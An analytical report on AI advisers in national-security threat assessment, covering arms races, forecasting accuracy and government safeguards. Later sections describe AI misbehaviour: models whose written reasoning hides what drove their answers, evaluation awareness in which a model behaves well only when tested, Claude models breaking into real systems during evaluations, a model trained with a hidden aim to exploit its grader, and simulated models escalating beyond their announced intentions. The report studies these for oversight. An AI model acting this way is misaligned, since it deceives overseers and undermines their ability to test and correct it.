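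*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) had GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini play a repeated game in which both players did well by showing restraint but either could gain by striking first. Some models were much more aggressive than others from the start, but changes to the rules had similar effects on all of them. A known final round or a third player made simultaneous attacks a larger share of the conflicts. Letting the players communicate reduced simultaneous attacks, and the wars that remained were more often attacks by one side alone. Two AI-advised governments might also do better if they kept talking, though governments, unlike models playing for points, have secret plans to protect and voters to answer to.

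A bias in favour of one country has a different effect from a general tendency to exaggerate threats. Suppose Washington and Beijing both used a model with a pro-American slant. Washington would think China's intentions more hostile than they are, Beijing would think America's less hostile than they are, and in Richardson's equations the two errors would partly cancel. China might fail to prepare for a real threat, but the race would be slower. If each government instead used a model that favoured its own country, both would overestimate the other's hostility. Bladon and Bent's tests suggest the second case is more likely, because most of the models they studied shifted towards their developer's side during post-training. In this respect, separate national AI systems could intensify an arms race more than a shared one would.

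### A person, a machine or a fault

When a government detects an aggressive move by its rival, it usually asks what the rival's leaders intended. If the rival uses AI, the leaders may have ordered the move on an AI system's advice, a system may have acted without them, or something may have malfunctioned. Each explanation implies something different about the leaders' intentions, but all three can look the same from outside.

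In the experiment that Chivvis and Kavanagh cite, American national security experts favoured retaliation more strongly after an accident involving an AI-enabled weapon. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Algorithms and Influence*, conclude that such experts are less forgiving of a faulty AI system than of a person who makes a similar mistake.

A malfunction is weaker evidence of hostility than an order, but the experts may have blamed the rival for choosing to deploy a system it could not control. If so, their reaction makes some sense, because a state that expects punishment for AI accidents has a reason to test its weapons properly. But it also means that an accident neither side wanted could leave a lasting grievance. In the worked example, doubling A's grievance from 1 to 2 raises the final level on both sides from 10 units to about 15.

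More reassuringly, the same research found that the experts were less likely to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when humans had. An alarming estimate might therefore have less effect if officials knew it came from a machine. But these were survey answers about imaginary events, and the researchers published them in October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT made language models familiar to the public. Officials who now use such models every day may trust them more.

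Unlike the experts, the models in Payne's simulated nuclear crises did not know when they were judging an accident. Simulated accidents happened on 46 turns, across 18 of the 21 games. The program prompted the model responsible to consider informing its opponent, but no model did, and the opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. After one accident by Claude, GPT-5.2 correctly observed that Claude's signals were unreliable, but it attributed this to Claude's tendency to escalate.

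Payne calls this the *fundamental attribution error*, the habit of explaining other people's behaviour by their character when circumstances are the cause. The charge is a little harsh, because Claude often went further than it had announced on purpose, so an opponent that assumed deliberate escalation would frequently have been right. An admission might not have helped either, since a state can blame a machine malfunction for a provocation whether it regrets the act or planned it. A rival could not safely believe the claim without some way to check it.

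### The case that better estimates calm a race

More accurate estimates should slow an arms race driven by false ones. In the worked example, suppose both states start with a 10 per cent overestimate and are heading for 100 units each. If only A corrects its error, the final levels fall to about 18 units for one state and 17 for the other. A can get most of the benefit without B's agreement or even B's knowledge.

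The political scientist Sarah Kreps makes the fullest argument of this kind in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work at least as well as people. Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when each state must guess what the other has built and what it would do in a crisis. Once AGI exists, governments could use it to simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade or how sanctions would affect its economy. She also sees an advantage in different systems giving similar answers, although critics dislike the uniformity AI brings to writing and art. Two governments with similar forecasts of where a crisis is heading would be less likely to stumble into it. A good system's answers could also challenge leaders'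 assumptions, as the Carnegie Endowment (2024) suggested after its Taiwan workshop.

Kreps attaches several conditions. Governments would need to be able to follow each other's progress, for example through published test results and the size of computing facilities. Their systems would need common assumptions and formats so officials could compare the forecasts. She admits that a state that opens up while its rival stays secret may put itself at a disadvantage, and that shared systems could spread a flawed assumption to everyone, particularly if governments treated the results as neutral truth. Her argument is therefore about accurate systems that both sides can see, and two secret systems with the same bias would produce the opposite result.

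Kreps concludes that moving faster towards AGI could be safer, because it would shorten the period of uncertainty. Miles Brundage, another contributor, thinks speed is the danger. He points out that AI companies now allow days or weeks for outside testing of new models, whereas they used to hold some back for months. The worked example supports neither view, since large errors over a short period can do as much damage as small errors over a long one.

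Accurate estimates also calm a race only if the truth is less frightening than what officials already believe. This was the case in 1961, when satellites and a spy showed how few missiles the Soviet Union had. A few years later, American defence secretaries were predicting too few Soviet missiles, so accurate estimates would have been more frightening. Scharre argues that AI could make surprise attacks harder by revealing preparations, and gives the example of American intelligence before Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Washington saw the build-up and shared what it knew with its allies, which helped them prepare. The estimate was right that Russia was a threat, and Russia invaded anyway.

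More knowledge on one side can increase fear on the other. If A's AI systems find all of B's mobile missile launchers, A will have an excellent estimate of B's forces, but B will worry that A could destroy the launchers in a first strike. James Fearon, in the same collection, doubts that AI would make such a strike reliable, since B could use decoys and move its launchers at random. Karl Mueller replies in effect that if B's leaders think A is about to gain this ability, they may act on the fear even if the technology would never have worked.

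### The supposed AI gap

Rivals now also try to estimate each other's AI capabilities, which are unusually hard to measure. Analysts can count aircraft and missiles, but Kreps notes that progress in AI lies in data, private code and computing centres that outsiders cannot easily inspect. Scharre asked how a government would know whether its drone-swarm software was better than its rival's, and the only sure test he could suggest was to fight.

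Claims about an AI gap between the United States and China are common. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has written that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance", a line quoted in Transformer's account of the industry's lobbying. *Computer says, “war”?* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) reports that when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a chatbot in January 2025, some commentators declared that America had already lost or forfeited the race. The American intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment described a Chinese strategy to become the most influential AI power by 2030, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*.

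JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) puts the United States ahead in the most advanced models and in computing power, and credits China with engineering talent and low-cost models. But public evidence covers only the models that companies release. Carlos Perez, a security specialist, told The Cipher Brief that China also runs models it has not made public, so the true gap "may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest". His caution is sensible, and it also applies to American companies' unreleased models. The danger is that officials will hear only that the gap may be smaller.

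Sceptics compare claims about new arms races with the missile gap. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) uses that episode as a warning against alarmism. It cites Daniel Ellsberg, a former RAND analyst, who recalled that American experts of the late 1950s believed they were in "a desperate race" with a totalitarian enemy. In both cases the estimates rested on little direct evidence, and some of the people raising the alarm were also selling the proposed solution.

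The comparison is weaker in other ways. Chinese AI plainly exists, and anyone can download and test some of the models, whereas the Soviet missile force that Americans feared hardly existed. Belief in the missile gap ended when satellites provided a missile count that nearly everyone could accept. Nobody has an equivalent number for AI, so a false belief about an AI gap could last longer.

Some critics reject the idea of a race. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) argues that there is no single finish line and that the two countries are taking different paths. Scharre told Rodriguez that AI accounts for only about 1 per cent of the American defence budget, and that the real contest is over which armed forces learn to use it well. The budget figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because private companies pay for most AI development. His second point is stronger, because a country could have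 the better chatbot and the worse army. A lead in commercial models is therefore a poor measure of military threat.

Defenders of the race reply that the rivalry is real. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group, traces it to the two governments' opposed ideas of how the world should be organised. It adds that Beijing uses state power to give Chinese companies an advantage at home and abroad. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, disputes much of Washington's strategy but agrees that the competition and its risks are real.

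That reply is convincing about the rivalry but not about the size of the gap. The Soviet Union was also a real rival with opposed aims during the missile gap, yet American estimates of its missiles were far too high. A government can consider China a serious competitor and still ask for evidence whenever someone reports that China has pulled ahead.

A mistaken belief in an AI gap could also make later estimates worse. Khlaaf and West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies and some safety organisations use a supposed arms race to justify weaker safety standards for military AI, and that this could leave the United States more vulnerable to China. An anxious government would rush to adopt new tools, including advisory AI systems. If officials skipped the tests that might have revealed an alarmist bias, their next estimate of China's AI could come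 from a less reliable adviser.

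## Why the advice is hard to check

An agency can test software that finds missile launchers in photographs by comparing its output with labels made by people. No similar set of known answers exists for what foreign leaders intend, which has always made human analysts' judgments hard to check. Language models' advice is even harder to check, because the reasoning they write down may not be what produced their answers and because they may behave differently in a test than in use.

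### Intentions seldom come to light

Disputes about weapons usually end, but those about intentions can go on for decades. Satellite photographs and evidence from a spy settled the argument over the missile gap about a year after the first usable film came back. But historians still disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were in 1983, although the Soviet Union no longer exists and its allies' archives are largely open.

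Even a war may not show whether the advice was right. If State B attacks, it may have been an aggressor all along, or it may have attacked because it feared State A's missiles. A single outcome also couldn't show that a model was wrong to put the chance that B was aggressive at 25 per cent, because that estimate allows for either possibility.

### A warning can change the event

A government that believes a warning will usually act on it, and its response may prevent the attack. Suppose a system gives ten correct warnings, and in six of those cases the government raises its readiness and the rival calls off the attack. The record will then contain ten warnings but only four attacks. Officials who judged the system by that record would trust it less because their own response had worked.

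A false warning can look correct. If it leads one government to go on alert, a rival may go on alert only in response, which seems to confirm the warning.

The American warnings before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 are easy to check because Russia went ahead anyway. A track record built from such cases would leave out the warnings that did the most good, which are those that prevented an attack.

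### The evidence is secret

Most outsiders who might check an assessment will never see the evidence for it. Outside evaluators of AI companies face a milder version of this problem. METR, an independent group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, examined internal evidence at Anthropic, which makes Claude, on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it. METR also wrote that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations,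 so readers might have remained uncertain even if they had seen it.

A legislator reading the public version of a threat assessment usually can't tell what was left out, because intelligence agencies don't publish a list of omissions. Secrecy also separates the people who would need to work together to check the advice. The supplier that trained the model may not see the intelligence, and the agency analysts who do see it know little about the training.

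### Attacks are rare

Suppose a rival prepares an attack in 1 per cent of years. A warning system detects 95 per cent of those preparations and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of the other years. Over 1,000 years, the average results would be as follows.

| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival is preparing an attack | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Rival is not preparing an attack | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |
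| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

Only 9.5 of the 59 warnings, or about 16 per cent, are right. The system is still useful, since a warning raises the probability of an attack from 1 to 16 per cent and silence lowers it to about 1 in 1,900. But an official who hears that the system "detects 95 per cent of attack preparations" could easily think that a warning is 95 per cent likely to be right. If the government should act only above 20 per cent, the threshold in the strait example, that misunderstanding would lead it to act when it should look for more evidence.

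If the false-alarm rate were 1 per cent, about half of the warnings would be right, and if it were 10 per cent, only about one in eleven would be. An agency would therefore want to measure the rate.

Suppose a supplier promises a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent when the true rate is 10. The agency counts false alarms in cases where it later learns that no attack was coming. It accepts a 5 per cent risk of wrongly rejecting a system that keeps the promise (a one-sided 5 per cent test) and wants an 80 per cent chance of catching one that breaks it (80 per cent power). The usual approximation for the number of cases is

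*n* = [(1.645√(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.842√(0.10 × 0.90)) / (0.10 − 0.05)]² ≈ 149

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the 5 per cent risk and the 80 per cent chance. So the agency needs about 150 resolved cases, in which it would expect seven or eight false alarms from a system that keeps the promise and 15 from one that doesn't.

With one rival and one assessment a year, that would take 150 years. Watching 30 countries would cut it to five years if the cases were independent, but the supplier would probably replace the model several times before then. Assessing the same rival every week wouldn't help much, because one large exercise could cause the same mistake every week it lasted. Ten years without a false alarm would prove very little, since the chance of that is 60 per cent for the system with the 5 per cent rate and 35 per cent for the system with the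 10 per cent rate.

Missed attacks are much harder to measure than false alarms. By the same formula, distinguishing a 95 per cent detection rate from a 90 per cent one requires about 150 real attack preparations. If a single rival prepares an attack once a century, observing that many would take about 15,000 years.

### Written reasoning may not explain the answer

Officials who can't check an assessment against the outcome might check the reasoning instead. Many language models now write out a *chain of thought*, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. Reading these steps can expose a mistake in arithmetic or an invented treaty, but they record only part of the computation that produces the answer. For example, a country's name could raise a threat estimate even if the written reasoning covers only troop movements.

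In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions, but they gave other reasons for their choices and almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic planted hints in questions and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged only about a quarter of the hints it used. Developers have since replaced those models, and newer ones may disclose such influences more often. But an official's stated opinion is a similar kind of hint, so a model could fit its assessment to that opinion without any sign of this in its reasoning.

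Training can make the problem worse. If developers reward a model for reasoning that looks good to a grader, the model learns to write that kind of reasoning. The commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* says that Anthropic had exposed its models' chains of thought to such grading pressure "quite a lot". The reasoning may still be true, but this pressure makes it weaker evidence of how the models reach their answers.

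An analyst can test a model's written explanation by changing the fact it depends on. If the explanation is that fuel trucks at a garrison raised the model's estimate to 25 per cent, the analyst can delete the trucks from the evidence and ask again several times. If the average stays at 25, the trucks were not the reason. This test may show that an explanation is wrong without revealing the right one.

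### Good behaviour in tests may not last

A model that does well on test questions might do badly on real requests simply because the tasks are different. A test question is often a tidy paragraph with five possible answers, while a real request may come with thousands of reports that contradict one another.

A model may also detect that it is being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. Invented countries and multiple-choice options are obvious clues. A misaligned model would have a reason to behave well when it noticed them, but ordinary training could also produce caution only in tests if developers mostly rewarded caution on questions that looked like tests. In either case, an agency could buy a system because it showed restraint in testing, and the system could then show less restraint in use.

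In a March review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) thought that evaluation awareness might have weakened the results of the company's alignment tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. She adds that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the companies' benchmarks.

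Models can also mistake reality for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real computer systems during security evaluations. The instructions had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it online. An advisory system could make the same mistake, since armed forces would probably use it for both exercises and real crises, which can look much alike on paper. A model that took a real crisis for an exercise might give bolder or duller advice than its testers saw, and tests on obviously artificial questions would not reveal which.

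### Scoring forecasts

In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) recounts how the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. Tetlock later ran tournaments in which people forecast world events, and researchers called the most accurate of them *superforecasters*.

The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 90 per cent forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

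*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) explains that the Brier score gives forecasters an incentive to report what they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is *q* but reports *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. But the penalty for a modest exaggeration is small. In the strait, reporting 25 per cent instead of 15 reversed the government's policy but would add only 0.01 to the expected score.

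An agency could better catch that error by checking its model's *calibration*, or how closely its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. It could collect the questions on which the model answered 25 per cent and count how many of the events occurred. If the true rate was 15 per cent, about 100 such questions would usually be enough to detect the difference, under the same test as before. The agency could learn the outcomes of that many in a year if it asked about routine events, such as whether a brigade will leave its garrison by June.

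The Brier score is almost useless for rare events. If attacks are under preparation in 1 per cent of years, a forecaster who says 1 per cent every year scores 0.0099. The warning system in the table, which reports 16 per cent when it gives a warning and 0.05 per cent when it doesn't, would score 0.0085. The scores differ by only 0.0014, although only the warning system provides a useful warning.

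#### The record in 2026

On ordinary questions, AI forecasts are now about as accurate as those of the best people. The main comparison is ForecastBench. Epoch AI points out that models can't have read the answers in training, because the benchmark asks about events that haven't happened yet. *Foresight Arena* (2026) reports that in ForecastBench's 2024 results, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096 (lower is better), the general public 0.121, and the best model without access to the crowd's forecasts 0.136. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report that GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 in a later round, still behind the superforecasters.

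In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The announcement, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, ranks a system from the company Cassi AI first. The system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. On questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites, it was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast.

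Metaculus, a forecasting site, found a similarly close result with fresh human forecasts. In summer 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out luck. A year earlier, the professionals had won by 20 points. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) also reports that four of the professionals each beat every bot.

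Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity on ForecastBench. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but some of its objections are sound. The human forecasts dated from 2024, and the superforecasters worked mostly alone, whereas they normally discuss questions and update their answers. The institute that runs ForecastBench acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment also complains that the benchmark includes questions such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, and that few of its questions resemble the new geopolitical problems clients bring to Good Judgment.

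Another objection is that models may be copying the forecasts they are given. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. Dominus (2026) calculated that none of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by August 2026, including the superforecaster median, had reliably beaten the price supplied with the question. An intelligence agency has no market price for a rival's intentions. The nearest equivalent is the view its analysts already share. A model that stuck closely to that view would score well whenever the analysts were right, but in 1960 it would have repeated the mistaken belief in a missile gap.

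None of these overall scores measures performance on geopolitics alone. ForecastBench, for example, mixes questions based on a database of armed conflicts with questions about share prices. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. In August 2026, when bots held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament, he thought the best models were close to that level. He discloses in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that he works with an AI forecasting company.

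Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional forecasting questions. Such strong results make it hard to argue that governments should prefer human forecasts on principle. But officials deciding how to arm need answers to conditional questions, such as whether B will back down if A deploys missiles and whether it will back down if A offers talks. A can do only one of these first, so at most one forecast gets a fair test. Alexander lists conditional forecasts among the areas where nobody yet knows how well AI's success will hold up. Good scores on routine questions would show that an adviser isn't generally alarmist or careless, but would be much weaker evidence of how well it judges a rival's plans for the next five years.

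### Replaying past cases

An agency could give a model the evidence that American analysts had in 1956 and ask how many bombers the Soviet Union would build. The answer might be accurate because the model has read about the bomber gap. Telling the model to ignore what happened later does not reliably solve this. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites a study from the same year that reached this conclusion, *Simulated ignorance fails*. Changing the names and dates may not help either, since the details of a famous crisis are easy to recognise.

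Replay works better with events after a model's training data ends. The Financial Times tested an AI system this way on American interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onwards, and the system did about as well as the market, according to Good Judgment. But central banks announce their decisions on a schedule, and there are few recent, clear cases of surprise attacks.

The best test material may be an agency's own unpublished files, which no commercial model has been trained on. Testing a model on them could show whether it would have detected that ten aircraft had circled the stands, or would have overrated a boast. The files would still be a biased sample, because an agency knows the answer mainly in cases that ended in an attack, a defection or an opened archive. Testers would also have to remove every document written with hindsight.

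Researchers can make up for the shortage of cases with simulated worlds, as *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) does for forecasting. They could run the same crisis twice, once with firmness and once with concessions, and compare the rival's responses. But the rival would behave according to its programmers' assumptions, so a high score would show only that the AI model could predict the simulation. VRYAN's builders, for example, would presumably have written a simulation in which a weak Soviet Union was in danger.

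### Swapping countries and repeating questions

Swapping country names can reveal whether a model treats the same facts differently depending on the country. Jensen and colleagues left current alliances out of their scenarios so they could put different states in the same position. But a difference between countries isn't necessarily a bias. If a model rates a North Korean missile test as more threatening than a French one, the difference may reflect relevant history. Analysts can ask the model which facts justify the difference and check them, though the model's explanation may not be the real reason.

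Swapping country names can't detect a bias that applies to every country. A model that exaggerated every country's hostility by the same amount would pass the test. In the worked example of an arms race, that was the more damaging kind of error, because it led both sides to overreact. Swaps are also hard to do with real intelligence reports. Replacing "China" with "India" achieves little if the report also names a Chinese missile and a Chinese port.

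Asking a model the same question repeatedly shows how much its answers vary by chance, and in the nuclear benchmark they often varied a lot. Averaging the answers reduces this variation but not bias. Suppose a model's estimates vary by about 15 percentage points from run to run and are also 10 points too high on average. The average of nine runs would vary by only about 5 points, but it would still tend to be 10 points too high. Officials may find the average more convincing than a single answer because it looks more stable.

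### Tracing claims to their sources

An advisory system can attach a source to every claim, and an analyst or another program can check whether the source supports it. This would catch many of the errors made before an assessment reaches an official, such as dropping a "probably" from a summary or counting one planted article as five reports. In 1984, an attached source would have shown readers in Moscow that the London station's item about a cruise missile exercise came from a British newspaper.

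A citation doesn't show whether the source is right. In Minab, a system could have correctly cited the American map that still marked the school as part of a military base. Claims about a rival's deliberations often rest on one person's account of a closed meeting, which is hard to check.

Citations also don't show what evidence the model left out. A model that has read 10,000 reports can probably find 20 accurate ones to support either view of a rival. An analyst would learn more by also asking for the best evidence against the conclusion, then searching the files independently for anything missing from both lists.

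### Auditing models for hidden aims

An *alignment audit* checks a model for hidden aims. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, tested whether such audits work by training a model that secretly tried to exploit flaws in the system that graded it, then asking four teams to find the hidden aim. Three teams found it. The team that failed could only question the model, while the others could also examine its internal workings and training data. An agency that rents a commercial model may have much the same access as the team that failed. The exercise was easier than a real audit in one respect, because the teams knew there was something to find.

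The companies that build the models have far more access but still have trouble ruling out hidden aims. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic argued that it was "very unlikely" to have missed severe misalignment across a wide range of situations. It gave four supporting arguments and claimed no more than "unlikely" for any of them alone. Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't share a weakness. If a model could recognise tests, for example, that might undermine the evidence from both current and earlier models.

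METR reviewed this part of the report in October 2026, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples left out of the public version also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

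METR's review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The review is likely to become less reassuring over time because it depends on limits to what models can do, and those limits are shrinking.

The search for Claude's break-ins shows how easily a company can miss misconduct in its own records. Anthropic first had AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts, and they found three incidents. They missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access, which included a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic could at least look for web addresses, but an auditor looking for exaggerated threats in AI advice would have to know how dangerous the foreign country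 really was.

METR and Anthropic were mainly concerned with catastrophes that misaligned models might cause, not with biased intelligence estimates. An audit good enough to rule out hidden aims would still give a government one less reason to distrust the advice. But it would not detect honest mistakes, such as those caused by skewed training text or sycophancy.

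## Safeguards inside government

Officials can rarely verify an AI system's judgement of a rival's intentions, so most safeguards govern how people produce and use the advice. Some of these safeguards predate language models.

### Rules for writing assessments

American intelligence agencies must follow Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees them. The director approved the standards again in June 2023, according to *IC Analytic Standards*. Analysts must describe their sources, including each source's access, possible motives and age, which would help stop a newspaper story from being mistaken for a spy's report. They must separate evidence from assumptions and explain what follows if an important assumption is wrong, as the assumption about Soviet aims was in the 1956 bomber forecast. They must also explain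 any change from their earlier judgements. If an agency's estimate rose because its supplier had installed a new AI model, the agency would have to say that the new model, rather than any action by the rival, had caused the change.

Analysts have to express probability in fixed terms. "Very unlikely" means 5 to 20 per cent and "unlikely" means 20 to 45 per cent. In the strait example, the better policy changes when the chance that State B is aggressive passes 20 per cent. That happens to be the boundary between the two terms, so an official would see different words for a 15 per cent and a 25 per cent chance. If the policy threshold were 30 per cent, "unlikely" would cover chances on both sides of it, and the official couldn't tell from the word which policy was better. Analysts also may not state a probability and a level of confidence in the same sentence, because confidence describes the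 evidence rather than the likelihood of the event. Someone can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, while someone who knows almost nothing about a foreign leader might, with low confidence, give a 50 per cent chance that the leader is aggressive.

David Budescu and colleagues found in 2009 that readers of climate reports often understood the fixed terms for probability differently from the official definitions, even when they had the definitions in front of them. Printing the percentages beside the words helped. ODNI uses a scale to rate how well assessments comply with the standards, but van Gelder (2019), in *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound*, questioned whether the scale was reliable or valid.

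Language models could make those ratings less informative. A model can supply source descriptions, approved probability terms and alternative hypotheses for almost any conclusion, so a slanted assessment might score well. The directive also applies only to intelligence agencies, so a military planner who asks a chatbot what a rival wants does not have to follow it.

### Two weights for each scenario

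After reviewing the overconfident American estimates of 1984, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board proposed that analysts set out in full every major explanation of the evidence on the most important questions. They would estimate both the probability that each explanation is correct and the risk to the country if the government wrongly rejects it.

Suppose a rival has cancelled army leave and moved missiles out of their garrisons, and analysts see two explanations. Losses are in arbitrary units.

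| Explanation | Probability | Cost of wrongly rejecting it | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival is putting on a show for propaganda | 80% | 5 | 4 |
| The rival fears an attack and may strike first | 20% | 100 | 20 |

The official should guard against the second explanation first, although it is probably false. If announcing the government's next exercise in advance could reduce the loss from 100 to 30 if that explanation is true, the expected loss would fall from 20 to 6.

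The second explanation remains top-ranked as long as its probability is above 5/105, or about 5 per cent, so an AI adviser that reported 10 per cent instead of 20 would do little harm. Errors in the costs matter more than errors in the probability. If the true cost were 20 instead of 100, the two explanations would tie.

If scenarios are ranked by probability multiplied by harm, an official who wants more missiles could give a surprise attack a harm score of 1,000, so that a 1 per cent chance of it outweighs a 99 per cent scenario with a score of 5. It would help if officials set the harm scores before seeing the analysts' probabilities. When a model only recommends an action, nobody can tell whether the probabilities or the harm scores drove the advice.

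The board based its case for the method on one episode. ODNI has adopted part of the idea. Directive 203 calls for analysts to consider alternatives, especially when unlikely events could have large effects, but it does not require them to assess the consequences of each one. The board expected analysts to change only if policymakers insisted on it and refused "to accept anything less".

### Independent second opinions

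The board did not want estimates to come out of a "governmental debating society", so it said it was not asking for rival teams or more dissenting opinions. Team B had shown the risk of choosing a second team for its views. A less adversarial method is to put the same question to several advisers who cannot see one another's answers.

Suppose three advisers answer yes-or-no questions and each is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8 per cent. If they always err together, the chance is 10 per cent, and the second and third advisers add nothing. The middle row of the table covers advisers who all give the same answer on a random half of the questions and answer independently on the rest.

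| How the advisers err | Wrong majority of three | Wrong majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| Together half the time | 6.4% | 5.4% |
| Always together | 10% | 10% |

In the middle case, adding more advisers would never bring the figure below 5 per cent. Unanimous advice is also much less reliable. When three independent advisers agree, they are wrong about once in 730 times, but three advisers who agree in the middle case are wrong about once in 17.

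Language models may well be closer to the bottom row than the top. They learn from much of the same public text, and their developers train them in similar ways to please similar users. The agency then gives them the same documents and the same question. If the map is out of date, as it was at Minab, three models will get the building wrong even if they all reason flawlessly. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in 2025 and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. Those questions were not about foreign governments, so the figure for threat assessment could be higher or lower.

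Besides using AI models from different suppliers, an agency can make its advisers more independent of each other in several ways. It could give one team only satellite images and another only intercepted messages, word the question differently for each, and include a person who has read none of the models' answers. It should choose the advisers in advance and report every answer, because staff may otherwise keep only the ones they like. These steps take work, and splitting the evidence leaves each adviser with less information.

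### Testing before purchase

The Council on Foreign Relations' *DoD's AI Balancing Act* (2025) reports that some companies have marketed language models as immediate replacements for human analysts in combining sensitive intelligence. It urges the Pentagon to introduce systems in stages and to build its own technical staff to test such claims. Kuntz's *Artificial Intelligence And War* (2025) warned that the Pentagon lacked tools to predict the accuracy of its algorithms.

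Testers independent of the supplier could check whether a model favours the supplier's home country, or rates a threat as more serious when an official has already said it is. The tests would work best with unpublished files and questions that the supplier has never seen. It would still be hard to measure how often the model falsely warns of war, because there are so few cases where we know whether the threat was real. Passing the tests could also do harm by making officials too trusting, since the West Point cadets became more trusting when they were simply told that a system had been tested.

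The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, gave officials 120 days, until early October, to submit standard test methods. It also requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that American personnel depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This rule was mainly meant to prevent companies from switching systems off, and followed a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over what Anthropic's models could be used for. But it could also stop a supplier from quietly replacing a model with one that judges rivals differently.

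Under President Biden, companies voluntarily submitted advanced models to a civilian standards body. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, former NSA official Vinh Nguyen explains that the new policy brings testing inside the national security agencies. Testers there can use secret material, which matters greatly for threat assessment. They are independent of the companies supplying the models but not of the agencies buying them, because they work for organisations whose leaders have ordered rapid adoption.

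### Records of prompts and sources

The main American rules on AI in intelligence are in Directive 505, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Agencies must audit their AI systems periodically and list each model in a central register. They must tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI has produced or substantially influenced data, unless secrecy or operational needs prevent it. They must also keep data traceable from a system's inputs to its outputs as far as practicable. Federal News Network reported that a separate ODNI standard covers how to cite public and commercial information, including AI services.

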